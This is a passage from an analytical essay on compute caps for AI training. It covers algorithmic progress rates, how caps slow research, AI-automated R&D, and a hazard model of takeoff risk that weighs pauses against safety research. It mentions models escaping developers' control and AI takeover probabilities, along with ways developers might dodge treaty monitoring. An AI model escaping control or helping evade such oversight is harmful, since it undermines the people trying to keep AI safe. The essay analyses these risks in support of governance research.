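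Controlled experiments point to much slower progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Most of the refinements they tested saved little compute, and together they cut compute by less than a factor of 10, whereas Ho's 2024 study had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Much of the missing gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer. That gain grew with how far the models were trained: the transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute of 2023 models, added the gain from better balancing model size and data, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1x a year. The extrapolation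 covers roughly five orders of magnitude, so this total is uncertain too.

If a new method helps more at larger scale, the value of a differs between caps. A developer held at 10^24 FLOP would gain less from the method than one at 10^26, and the low fixed cap would last longer than the formula implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version in an appendix, where better algorithms add nothing until there is enough compute to use them. Under a fixed cap, capability would then rise only until the algorithms had caught up with the compute. The paper also gives a reason not to count on this, which is that companies may have found methods that suit large runs simply because they were planning large runs, and developers under a cap would look for other methods.

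In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested data as well as algorithms by training small models on every pairing of the published training recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. The compute needed for a given score fell by 1.57x a year. Better data contributed a 12-fold gain over the period, and better recipes contributed a 3.7-fold gain. Their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the low fixed cap. They expect careful data selection to matter less in large models, and some recipe improvements to matter more. Gundlach's later estimate, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, is about 1.6x a year with the data and model size held constant.

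In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) show how much estimates of efficiency progress depend on whose progress one measures. They studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Improvements shared across the industry cut the compute needed by 7.5x in about 20 months, or roughly 3.4x a year. But among the leading developers, the smallest amount of compute that reached a modest fixed score fell 50-fold in little more than two years. Even inside one company, efficient models (at the 90th percentile) got 41 times as much out of their compute as inefficient ones (at the 10th). If efficiency triples every year, that gap equals 3.4 years of progress. Some of the gap reflects specialisation and luck, but a regulator has to worry about the best model anyone can train under the cap, and the average rate is a poor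 guide to that model.

Several other estimates are close to 3x a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about 3x from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 3.2x, with a 90 percent interval from 1.5x to 6.8x, and concludes that the data on prices and on training agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that the matching numbers describe different things, and that the savings in running models come mostly from distillation. The objection is a good one here, because the effect of a cap on training depends on the compute needed to build a model, not on the price of running a finished one.

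Progress also differs between skills. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best scores that developers can get from a given amount of pre-training. On four of six tests, the limits fitted to earlier models described later ones with an error below 2 percent, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. A danger that depends on mathematical reasoning could therefore arrive well before one that depends on the skills in the other tests.

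Ho's best guess, including post-training (the later stages that teach a model to reason and follow instructions), is 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. He calls the evidence shoddy and presents the estimate as his own view rather than Epoch AI's. For a danger that no existing model poses, the relevant rate is progress at the frontier with post-training included, so 6x to 10x is a more natural central guess than the catch-up figures or the results from experiments on pre-training alone. At those rates, the low fixed cap in the example lasts about a year longer than the high falling cap. At 2x a year, the bottom of Ho's interval, the high falling cap holds forever.

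The formula also holds only if the rate stays constant, but AI systems that do research could speed it up. METR, a group that measures AI capabilities, looked for signs of this in public records of algorithmic improvement. Its *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) reports no appreciable acceleration so far, even in two series of records that include contributions from language models. METR finds this somewhat puzzling, given recent claims about AI-driven optimisation. Public records would miss any speed-up that companies kept private.

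### An unknown danger level

The value of D is even less certain than the value of a. As MIRI points out, developers' forecasts of a model's loss assume fixed algorithms and data quality, so they can't show what a given amount of compute will achieve as both improve.

Some forecasters use a range of values instead. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from a method that gives only an upper bound on the compute needed. To correct for that, the tool shrinks its distribution by a factor of 5/7 around 10^25 FLOP. If the factor applies to the exponent's distance from 25, a requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30. With threefold progress a year and a fixed cap, this shortens the wait by 4.2 years.

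Suppose D is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 10^25 to 10^31 FLOP. This range is also illustrative, and its midpoint is the 10^28 used so far. The table gives the chance that developers at the cap have already passed D.

| Time since the start | Low fixed cap, 3x progress | High falling cap, 3x progress | Low fixed cap, 6x progress | High falling cap, 6x progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
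| First day | 0% | 17% | 0% | 17% |
| 3 years | 7% | 25% | 22% | 41% |
| 6.6 years | 36% | 36% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 years | 63% | 46% | 100% | 96% |

With a single value for D and threefold progress, the high falling cap looked three years better. When D is uncertain, that cap has a one in six chance of allowing dangerous training on its first day. It is more likely than the other schedule to have passed D for the first 6.6 years, and less likely after that. Faster algorithms raise both schedules' chances after the first day, but the switch still happens at 6.6 years. A government's choice between the schedules therefore depends on how much weight it gives the early years.

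Comparing average waits hides this. If there is any chance that algorithms improve by 2x a year or less, the high falling cap has some chance of lasting forever, so its average wait is infinite, even though it lasts less than three years if algorithms improve by 10x a year.

### Where the formula breaks

The formula assumes that progress is smooth and that models become more capable only through the capped training run. Gains made after that run break both assumptions. Ho cites an estimate that the step to early reasoning models improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. A sudden gain equivalent to multiplying compute by m has the same effect as dividing the danger level by m, so models reach that level ln(m)/(a + g) years sooner. If progress is threefold a year, a tenfold gain removes 2.1 years under the low fixed cap and 5.7 years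 under the high falling cap.

A training cap also leaves developers free to run a finished model for longer on each problem. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) thinks inspectors might also have to monitor the computing used to run models, although dangerous amounts of it may be possible only on large clusters that they already watch.

A cap on each run doesn't limit the number of runs or what goes into them. Barnett, who works at MIRI, warns that developers may learn to spread one large training run over many small clusters, each below the size inspectors monitor. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic such training would produce.

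Generated data creates another gap in compute limits, because the usual accounting includes the compute that trains a model but not the compute that produced its training data. A developer could run every permitted model continuously to write and filter text, then train the next model on the result without exceeding the cap. According to figures that Epoch AI quotes, DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with 3 percent of the training compute.

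Ho notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability but doesn't create a higher one. Under a cap, developers would therefore catch up quickly with the best existing models, then advance beyond them at the slower frontier rate. Suppose the best existing models used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, catching up runs at 16x a year, and progress beyond them runs at 3x a year. The low fixed cap would then last 5.0 years instead of 8.4, and the high falling cap 8.2 years instead of 11.4.

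Because the draft treaty leaves larger existing models in use, the capability available on its first day is far above what a new run of 10^24 FLOP could produce. Without distillation and with threefold progress a year, developers would need 5.7 years to match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Improving the old model would be quicker. If a tenfold post-training gain fitted within the treaty's allowance of 10^23 FLOP, the old model would reach the equivalent of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, half the danger level in the example. When a cap is set this far below the frontier, the limit on further training of old models may matter more than the limit on training new ones.

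If the danger level is already below the cap, as it may be for some dangers, the formula gives a negative wait. When MIRI explained its thresholds, AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model also includes weaker systems that could substantially speed up the development of a directly harmful one, or that somebody could modify into one, which lowers D further.

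A training cap comes too late for a model that has already been trained. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. The files of the leading open models take up only about a terabyte, so a government that deleted every copy might have no way to prove it to its rivals.

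## Whether compute limits also slow the discovery of better algorithms

The waits in the previous section assume that a cap doesn't affect how fast algorithms improve. But researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which need chips. A schedule that takes chips away therefore lowers the rate of algorithmic progress, a, as well as the compute available for training. Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about how much a falls. In one, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in what AI systems can do. The other estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the improvements in two leading open models on eight chips.

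### Adding research compute to the formula

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, describe AI research with a standard equation from the economics of innovation. If A is the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and E is the compute spent on experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

The exponent λ is the research elasticity, or how strongly the speed of research responds to compute. At 0.5, the illustrative value in Gan's model, quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. The exponent β describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find. When β is positive, a constant research budget produces ever smaller percentage gains, and steady progress needs a growing budget. The rate of progress eventually settles at

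a = (λ/β) × the growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which means algorithms improve almost as fast as research inputs grow.

The table applies the equation to the low fixed cap (10^24 FLOP) and the high falling cap (10^26 FLOP, halving every year). The danger threshold is again 10^28. Both exponents are 0.5, and research compute tripled every year before the restriction, which gives the same threefold yearly progress as before.

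| Research compute after the restriction begins | Low fixed cap reaches D after | High falling cap reaches D after |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps tripling every year | 8.4 years | 11.4 years |
| Drops to a tenth, then triples every year | 10.5 years | 17.0 years |
| Grows 1.7-fold a year | 14.3 years | Never |
| Stays at its starting level | 180 years | Never |

Cutting the research budget once has the same effect as lowering the starting level of the training cap. Algorithms end up ten times less efficient than they would have been, which adds about two years under the low fixed cap, and then progress returns to its old speed. Limiting the growth of the research budget slows the rate of progress. At 1.7-fold growth, algorithms no longer improve fast enough to offset a cap that halves every year.

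The 180-year figure illustrates how sensitive the formula is and shouldn't be read as a forecast. With both exponents at 0.25 instead of 0.5, the wait under a frozen research budget falls to 33 years. The equation also leaves out the researchers, human or AI, who might learn to do more with the same chips.

### From compute growth to longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues studied ordinary slowdowns in compute growth, not legal caps. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains that companies may soon struggle to keep expanding at the present pace because new data centres and chip factories take years to build. To estimate a slowdown's effect, the three researchers used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven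 months, and OpenAI's compute for training and experiments also grew at a roughly steady rate.

In their argument, the time horizon depends on effective compute, so its growth rate is proportional to the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. By the equation above, algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to experimental compute. If companies split their research and development compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, both kinds of compute grow at the same rate as the total. Halving the growth rate of the total therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

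The second step assumes that experiments alone limit algorithmic progress. This rules out a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the improved systems do better research, and progress keeps speeding up without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their forecasts only for the period before any such acceleration begins.

They then used OpenAI's spending plans, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens in the slow years. The researchers also built a web tool that converts any path of compute into a path of time horizons,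 so anyone can test a proposed schedule.

The paper tests the theory by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. With the algorithms held constant, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope shared by both families explained about 91 percent of the remaining variation, or 95 percent after a correction for models trained on an inefficient amount of data. The line flattened a little at the highest levels of compute. If that flattening is real, a compute slowdown would delay the point at which AI can do week-long tasks by seven years rather than two.

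This test held algorithms constant, so it can show how training compute affects the time horizon but not that experiments drive algorithmic progress. The evidence for that link is mostly that compute and the time horizon both grew steadily for six years, but OpenAI's staff did too. When Whitfill and colleagues included researchers as a contributor, halving the growth of compute alone reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The difference is small, but the estimate counts only human researchers, whose number at OpenAI has grown about 1.6-fold a year. The steady trend is also now in doubt, because METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. Unless the growth of compute sped up to match, something else was contributing.

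### Discoveries made with few chips

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at individual discoveries instead of overall growth. He listed 36 improvements to pre-training that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the best open models of 2024. For each improvement, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison. He also worked out how fast the researchers' hardware was.

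Many of the totals are tiny. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Eight H100s running at full speed could repeat them all in less than an hour and a half. Nine of the 36 improvements took negligible computation, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which can be checked without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware. Testing ZeRO, a method of spreading a model across many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s. A limit on operations and a limit on chips would therefore block different discoveries.

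Barnett then asked how many of the 36 discoveries would have been possible under various compute caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. He concludes that compute caps are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combine them with other measures, such as legal restrictions. MIRI's draft treaty combines a research ban with a limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored clusters, twice the eight-H100 limit that would have allowed about half the discoveries.

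The count suffers from survivorship bias, because published papers describe the experiments that worked and Barnett has no data on the failures and early explorations that came before them. If a team tries twenty ideas for every one it publishes, a discovery could take twenty times as much compute as he estimates. He also counts only the compute used for the paper that introduced each idea. Other teams often used much more to confirm that the idea worked in large models, and a company is unlikely to risk an expensive training run on an idea that nobody has tested at scale.

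The transformer, for example, took little compute to invent, but Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the older design grows with the scale of training. Researchers confined to small models could have discovered it without learning how valuable it was.

Half of the discoveries also may not amount to half of the progress, because Barnett counts a minor refinement the same as a breakthrough. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Amodei as saying that leading companies often find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and occasionally 10 times. About thirteen of the smallest improvements would together equal one of the largest. The transformer, at least, would have been well within the limit on chips.

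It is harder to tell which way the data's other weaknesses bias the estimate. The list covers only pre-training in open models, so it leaves out the private methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the post-training work behind reasoning models. The researchers in the sample also had no reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner, or run their chips for longer, so Barnett thinks his estimate overstates the cap's effect.

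The compute used to discover better algorithms has also grown, by about 2.5-fold a year among discoveries that needed a meaningful amount of calculation. If that continues, a typical discovery of this kind will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, or about four years on eight H100s running at full speed. A limit that would have allowed half of past discoveries could therefore prevent most future ones. But the cause of the trend is unclear. Researchers may use more compute because ideas have become harder to test, or because they have more chips.

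Barnett's result and that of Whitfill and colleagues can both be true, because a cap can delay a discovery without preventing it. Finding the idea takes many attempts, and each attempt takes compute. Barnett measured what one successful project reported, whereas the growth equation covers the whole search, including the failures and the confirmation at scale. His count is good evidence against the bottom row of the table, where freezing research compute postpones danger for more than a century, but much weaker evidence against the rows above, where a research cap adds a few years.

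### Capping one run or all research

Final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate for OpenAI. If a cap on single training runs applies only to these, researchers can keep using the rest, and may also gain the chips that training no longer needs. The schedule then stays in the top row of the table, whereas a cap on all research compute moves it to a lower row.

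A training cap might even speed up some research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the possibility that research progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest models, which they calculate by dividing research compute by the compute of a frontier training run. If a cap makes the largest permitted run ten times smaller and leaves research compute unchanged, the company can run ten times as many experiments at the permitted size. Its algorithms for small models might then improve faster, which would shorten the wait.

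Some methods work only in large models, so small experiments can't uncover them. Calero gives the example of reasoning, which he thinks nobody could have made work at the scale of GPT-2, however much compute they spent on small experiments. A training cap would prevent such discoveries as well as the large models themselves. It also takes effect at once, whereas a cap on research compute helps only over the medium to long term, as the missing discoveries accumulate. This is a reason to use both caps, as Calero proposes.

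A cap on research compute has to cover more than one company to work well. Companies copy one another's ideas and read published research, so a capped company still benefits from experiments elsewhere. Calero thinks a cap on the whole field may be necessary. A research cap is also harder to enforce than a cap on large training runs, because research compute is spread over thousands of small jobs that are less conspicuous than one large run.

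### Whether AI labour can replace experiments

How well a research cap works in the long run depends on whether more or better researchers can make up for missing compute. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and compute. If σ is above 1, enough labour can replace the compute. If σ is below 1, a shortage of compute eventually means that extra labour adds almost nothing. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour always helps, but by less and less.

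At σ = 1, it doesn't take much extra labour to offset a compute cap. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour a weight of about two thirds in research and compute one third. If a government froze research compute that had been tripling every year, the effective workforce would have to grow about 2.8-fold a year instead of 1.6-fold for algorithms to keep improving as fast as before. No company could hire people that quickly, but AI systems might supply the extra labour.

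Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how much compute and labour AI companies buy. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest that one can substitute for the other. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, they estimated σ at 2.58, well within the range where labour can replace compute.

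They then repeated the calculation with near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. Frontier models had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each operation got cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

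We can't tell from the data which of the two results is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. In his later paper, Whitfill used an estimate that final training runs took a tenth of the total, which implies that research took nine times as much compute as those runs. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

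AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the time that experiments take to hold back progress even if AI supplied unlimited thinking. But they also expected AI to learn much more from limited compute by catching bugs, stopping bad experiments early and choosing projects that don't need large experiments. Overall, they guessed that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were.

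*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* uses a thought experiment to argue that more research labour would speed up progress even with the same compute. Imagine a company with as much compute as a leading AI developer, but a fifth as many employees, who work fifty times more slowly and are less talented. Most people would expect it to make much less progress. By the same logic, a company with a huge number of fast AI researchers should make much more progress than today's companies. The argument fails if extra labour helps a lot up to about the present level and hardly at all beyond it. That would be a strange coincidence, though less strange given that companies choose how many people to hire for the compute they have.

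There is little direct evidence on how far AI labour can yet replace human researchers. METR (2026) compared people and AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each further 1 percent improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on AI agents, METR estimated that the agents were better value than people only for budgets somewhere below $3,000. The runs were preliminary, and experiments in the contest are cheap because the models are small. If AI labour is often not worth its cost even there, it is unlikely to have been a close substitute for compute in mid-2026, but better models could change that quickly.

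AI systems that do research also need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates the compute used to run experiments from the compute used to run the AI systems that propose them, and treats a shortage of either as a possible bottleneck. If a cap covered only experiments or training runs, a company could use the freed chips to run more AI researchers. A cap on both uses also limits AI labour, so it remains more effective if σ is high.

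### When AI systems do the research

*AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025) presents the most detailed model of this process, built by the AI Futures Project. The model divides research into coding, research taste and experiments. Better coding lets a company set up experiments faster. Better taste means choosing more useful experiments and learning more from each. Once AI has automated coding, further improvements in coding matter less and less, because there isn't enough compute to run all the experiments.

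Taste can still improve without more chips. If it improves faster than ideas become harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even with a constant amount of compute. In other runs of the model, the acceleration fades and superintelligence isn't reached until more hardware is available. Some of the model's inputs are based on data and the rest are guesses. The model also leaves out the possibility that a company with plenty of AI labour could get round the bottleneck by switching to research that needs fewer experiments.

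METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets σ between labour and compute at 1 and assumes that AI never automates all of the work. The work left to people then limits the speed-up in labour to at most 10-fold at 90 percent automation and 100-fold at 99 percent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves out the experimental bottleneck, so its conditions for a rapid acceleration don't show what a research cap would prevent.

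The AI Futures Project modeled progress under its compute floors and under its nine-month lag on the models used for research, starting when AI fully automates software engineering. Counting the help from published safety research, the floors leave capability research with the equivalent of 10 percent of a company's compute. The group projects that progress is faster under the lag than under the floors at low levels of capability, and slower at high levels.

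Gan's simpler equations show why. In his scenario a company's compute doubles every six months, half of it goes to capability research, and the best AI at the end of the takeoff period does research ten times as fast as the AI at the start. At full speed the period lasts 18 months. Putting the two rules into his equations gives these times:

| Rule | First half of the capability gain | Second half | Whole takeoff period |
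|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 15 months | 3 months | 18 months |
| Floors, with 10 percent effectively left for capability research | 24 months | 4 months | 28 months |
| Nine-month model lag | 20 months | 6 months | 26 months |

These results follow from Gan's illustrative numbers, not from the AI Futures Model, but they have the same pattern. The floors add nine months to the first half and only about one to the second, because by then the company's total compute has grown and its AI does research much faster. The lag has little effect early on, when a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one. Late in the period, models improve so quickly that using an old one is a serious handicap. Gan calculates that a rule would have to cut capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, or require models to be 21 months old, to delay the end of the period by a full year.

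The research elasticity changes the result for the floors only modestly. If cutting compute removes AI researchers as well as experiments, the elasticity could be closer to 1 than to 0.5. Raising it to 1 and keeping the full-speed period at 18 months lengthens the period under the floors from 28 months to 31. The change is modest because a higher elasticity makes the initial cut slow research more, but also makes the later growth in the company's compute speed it up more.

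The lag depends much more on how useful AI is as a researcher. If better models didn't speed up research, requiring the use of old ones would cause no delay, but the floors would still lengthen 18 months to 28.

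## How delay changes the chance of catastrophe

Compute floors, or a ban on using the newest models for research, could lengthen the takeoff period by most of a year. The delay lowers the risk of catastrophe only if something in the extra months makes later AI safer. Otherwise it just postpones the catastrophe, and the world remains exposed to existing dangers in the meantime.

Suppose a government controls a powerful AI system and can choose when to switch it on. Switching it on today would carry a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, and safety research lowers that chance by a fifth each year. Until the system is running, the world also faces a 1 percent yearly risk of some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, which a safe system would prevent. These numbers are illustrative. The first year of waiting is well worth it, because it lowers the risk from the system from 50 percent to 40 percent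 and adds only about a 1 percent risk of another catastrophe. Each further year reduces the risk from the system by less. After 11 years that risk is about 4 percent, and waiting longer would add as much risk as it removed. Waiting 11 years raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50 percent to 86 percent. If the research had achieved nothing, the same wait would have lowered that chance to 45 percent.

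Gan builds this comparison into his model of the takeoff period and credits it to earlier work on when to deploy superintelligence, including a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The example is too simple for a takeoff, though, because its other danger has nothing to do with AI and its danger from AI arrives all at once. In a takeoff, the AI systems already in use are dangerous too, and companies keep replacing them with stronger ones.

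### Danger from time and danger from progress

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, separate risk that accrues with time from risk that accrues with progress. Gan uses Bostrom's names for a similar pair:

- State hazard is the danger of having AI of a given capability in use. A model that runs for two years has twice as long to escape its developers' control as a model that runs for one.
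- Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Developers face it once for each gain in capability, whether the gain takes them a month or a year.

If all risk were of the first kind, faster progress would be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this by adding up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over dates. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time the world spends there, so moving through a dangerous level faster lowers the total. Stopping would be the worst choice, because staying at a level with a constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe certain in the long run.

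In one model of risk from progress, the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to some power. If the power is 1, speed doesn't affect the total hazard, because going half as fast halves the monthly hazard but doubles the number of months. If the power is 2, going half as fast halves the total hazard. This could happen if running several risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after another. If the power is one half, going half as fast raises the total hazard by 41 percent.

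In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This conclusion depends on conditions that weaken it as an argument against limiting compute. The 2024 version is about "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up protective technologies along with dangerous ones. It also relies on policy improving as societies get richer, because richer societies will give up more consumption for safety.

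If protection instead improves at a rate that doesn't depend on technology, faster progress can make eventual catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that shrinks with the square of the time elapsed. If technology grows with the square root of time, the cumulative hazard is 2 and the world has a 14 percent chance of surviving forever. If technology grows with time to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and the world has no chance of surviving forever.

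A compute limit slows capability research but can leave safety research unaffected, or even give it more chips. The limit then helps only if protection builds up fast enough to outweigh the danger of waiting.

### The parts of Gan's model

Gan measures capability, F, on a scale from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at the end of the takeoff period. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F)·√(xK)

Here K is the company's compute, x is the share of it that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is when AI of capability F helps with it. K doubles every six months whatever the rules are, and φ rises tenfold over the period. The square root comes from Gan's research elasticity of 0.5.

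Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, whose growth depends on the share of compute, s, that goes to it:

dS/dt = m·[½ + ½·√(s/0.05)]

At full speed, the company uses 5 percent of its compute for safety, the bracket equals 1, and safety knowledge, S, grows by m per month. Half of this growth needs no dedicated compute, because staff learn from studying the models that customers use. The other half comes from dedicated compute, which has diminishing returns. Raising the safety share from 5 percent to 25 percent makes S grow 1.6 times as fast, and using all compute for safety would make it grow only 2.7 times as fast.

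The hazard rate combines capability and knowledge:

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S)

The state hazard, h(F), is the monthly danger of having AI of capability F in use. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained, and multiplying it by the speed of progress gives a monthly figure. The last factor is the protection that safety knowledge, S, gives. Each increase of 0.69 in S halves both hazards, for the current AI system and every later one.

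Gan also has to choose how hazard rises with capability. He makes the rise steep, so that three quarters of the cumulative hazard at full speed comes from the upper half of the capability range, which the company crosses in about three months. The hazard rate goes from 0.0047 a month at the start to 1.20 at the end, when the chance of catastrophe in a single month at that rate would be 70 percent. He also assumes that, at every date, half of the full-speed hazard is state hazard and half is step hazard. Nobody has data on the steepness or the split.

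### Why slowing down can raise the risk

Leave safety knowledge out for a moment and consider a short stretch of time, dt, in which capability rises by dF. The hazard over that stretch is the rate multiplied by the time:

[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·dt = h(F)·dt + k(F)·dF

The time cancels out of the step hazard. Adding up all the stretches between F = 0 and F = 1 gives the cumulative hazard

H = ∫ h(F) dt + ∫ k(F) dF

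A slower company spends more time at each level, so the first integral grows, while the second stays the same because the company still covers the same range of capability. So if safety research produces nothing, slowing down at every level always raises the risk.

For example, suppose a company takes two months to cross some part of the range, with a state hazard of 0.05 a month and a total step hazard of 0.10, so the cumulative hazard is 0.20. At half the speed, the crossing takes four months and the cumulative hazard is 0.30. To make the slow crossing as safe as the fast one, the company needs enough extra safety knowledge to remove a third of that hazard.

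That knowledge would also protect every later model. The company pays for a delay at the level where it slows down and benefits at all the levels above, so a delay can be worthwhile even if it makes the current stage more dangerous. Gan works out the value of one extra month of pause as

(monthly growth in knowledge × hazard still ahead) − hazard of standing still

The value of delay is high at the start of the takeoff period, because nearly all the hazard is still ahead and the AI in use is fairly safe. It becomes negative near the end.

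### Where the numbers come from

Gan needs a value for m, the monthly growth in safety knowledge, to turn this formula into a probability. He infers it from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example, in which a government ceiling on risk lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75 percent to about 40 percent. The example also assumes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, and the group calls itself "highly uncertain about takeoff speed and alignment difficulty".

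Gan treats the fall from 75 percent to 40 percent as the result of a 12-month pause. He assumes that the company stops capability research at the Automated Coder milestone, its compute stops growing, safety research continues at its usual share, and development then follows the full-speed path a year late. This pause produces 40 percent when m is 0.0861, which means that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

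The arithmetic goes like this:

1. A 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.386.
2. The pause has no step hazard, but the AI already in use has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. That hazard falls as the company learns, so the 12 months count as only about 7.5 months at the initial rate. Waiting adds 0.018.
3. Twelve months of research add 12 × 0.0861 = 1.03 to S. The later hazard is therefore multiplied by e^(−1.03), or 0.356, and falls from 1.386 to 0.493.
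4. The total is 0.018 + 0.493 = 0.511, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40 percent.

Gan chose m so that a year's pause would reduce the risk to 40 percent. The calculation therefore shows how productive safety research would have to be for a pause to have that effect, not that a pause would have it. The AI Futures Project also had in mind a ceiling rather than a pause. The ceiling would also push companies towards safer methods and closer monitoring, but Gan attributes all of these benefits to twelve months of research.

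The value of m depends heavily on the 40 percent. The same calculation would give a monthly reduction of 3.6 percent instead of 8.3 percent if the group had written 60 percent, and 14.5 percent if it had written 20 percent.

Whether a pause at the start helps at all depends much less on these judgments. Waiting adds 0.018 in hazard and avoids 0.893, so the pause lowers risk as long as a month of research removes more than about 0.2 percent of later hazard. That threshold assumes, as Gan does, that AI at the Automated Coder level is nearly safe to leave running, with a hazard of about 3 percent a year. If it were ten times as dangerous and later hazard were the same, research would have to remove about 1.7 percent a month.

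Gan's papers on this model are single-author preprints, and he says the scenario's numbers are not estimates. They follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments and his own assumptions about how hazard and knowledge grow. He discloses that he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to derive and check the algebra, write the simulations and edit the text, and says he checked all the output. The derivation of the two kinds of hazard is easy to verify by hand, but the reliability of the percentages depends on the judgments behind them.

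### What compute floors do to the risk

In his version of the AI Futures Project's compute floors, Gan sets safety's share of compute at 25 percent and cuts capability research's share from 50 percent to 7.7 percent, the level at which the takeoff period ends exactly a year later than it otherwise would. He assumes that research speed scales with the square root of compute, so this 6.5-fold cut makes research 2.55 times slower at any given date and capability.

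The floors lengthen an 18-month takeoff to 30 months. If the company's compute stayed constant, the takeoff would last 2.55 times as long, or 46 months, but its compute keeps growing. The amount of research a company has done after t months is proportional to e^(0.0578t) − 1, where 0.0578 is half the monthly growth rate of compute. At full speed, this expression reaches 1.83 after 18 months. Under the floors, it has to reach 2.55 × 1.83 = 4.66, which takes 30 months.

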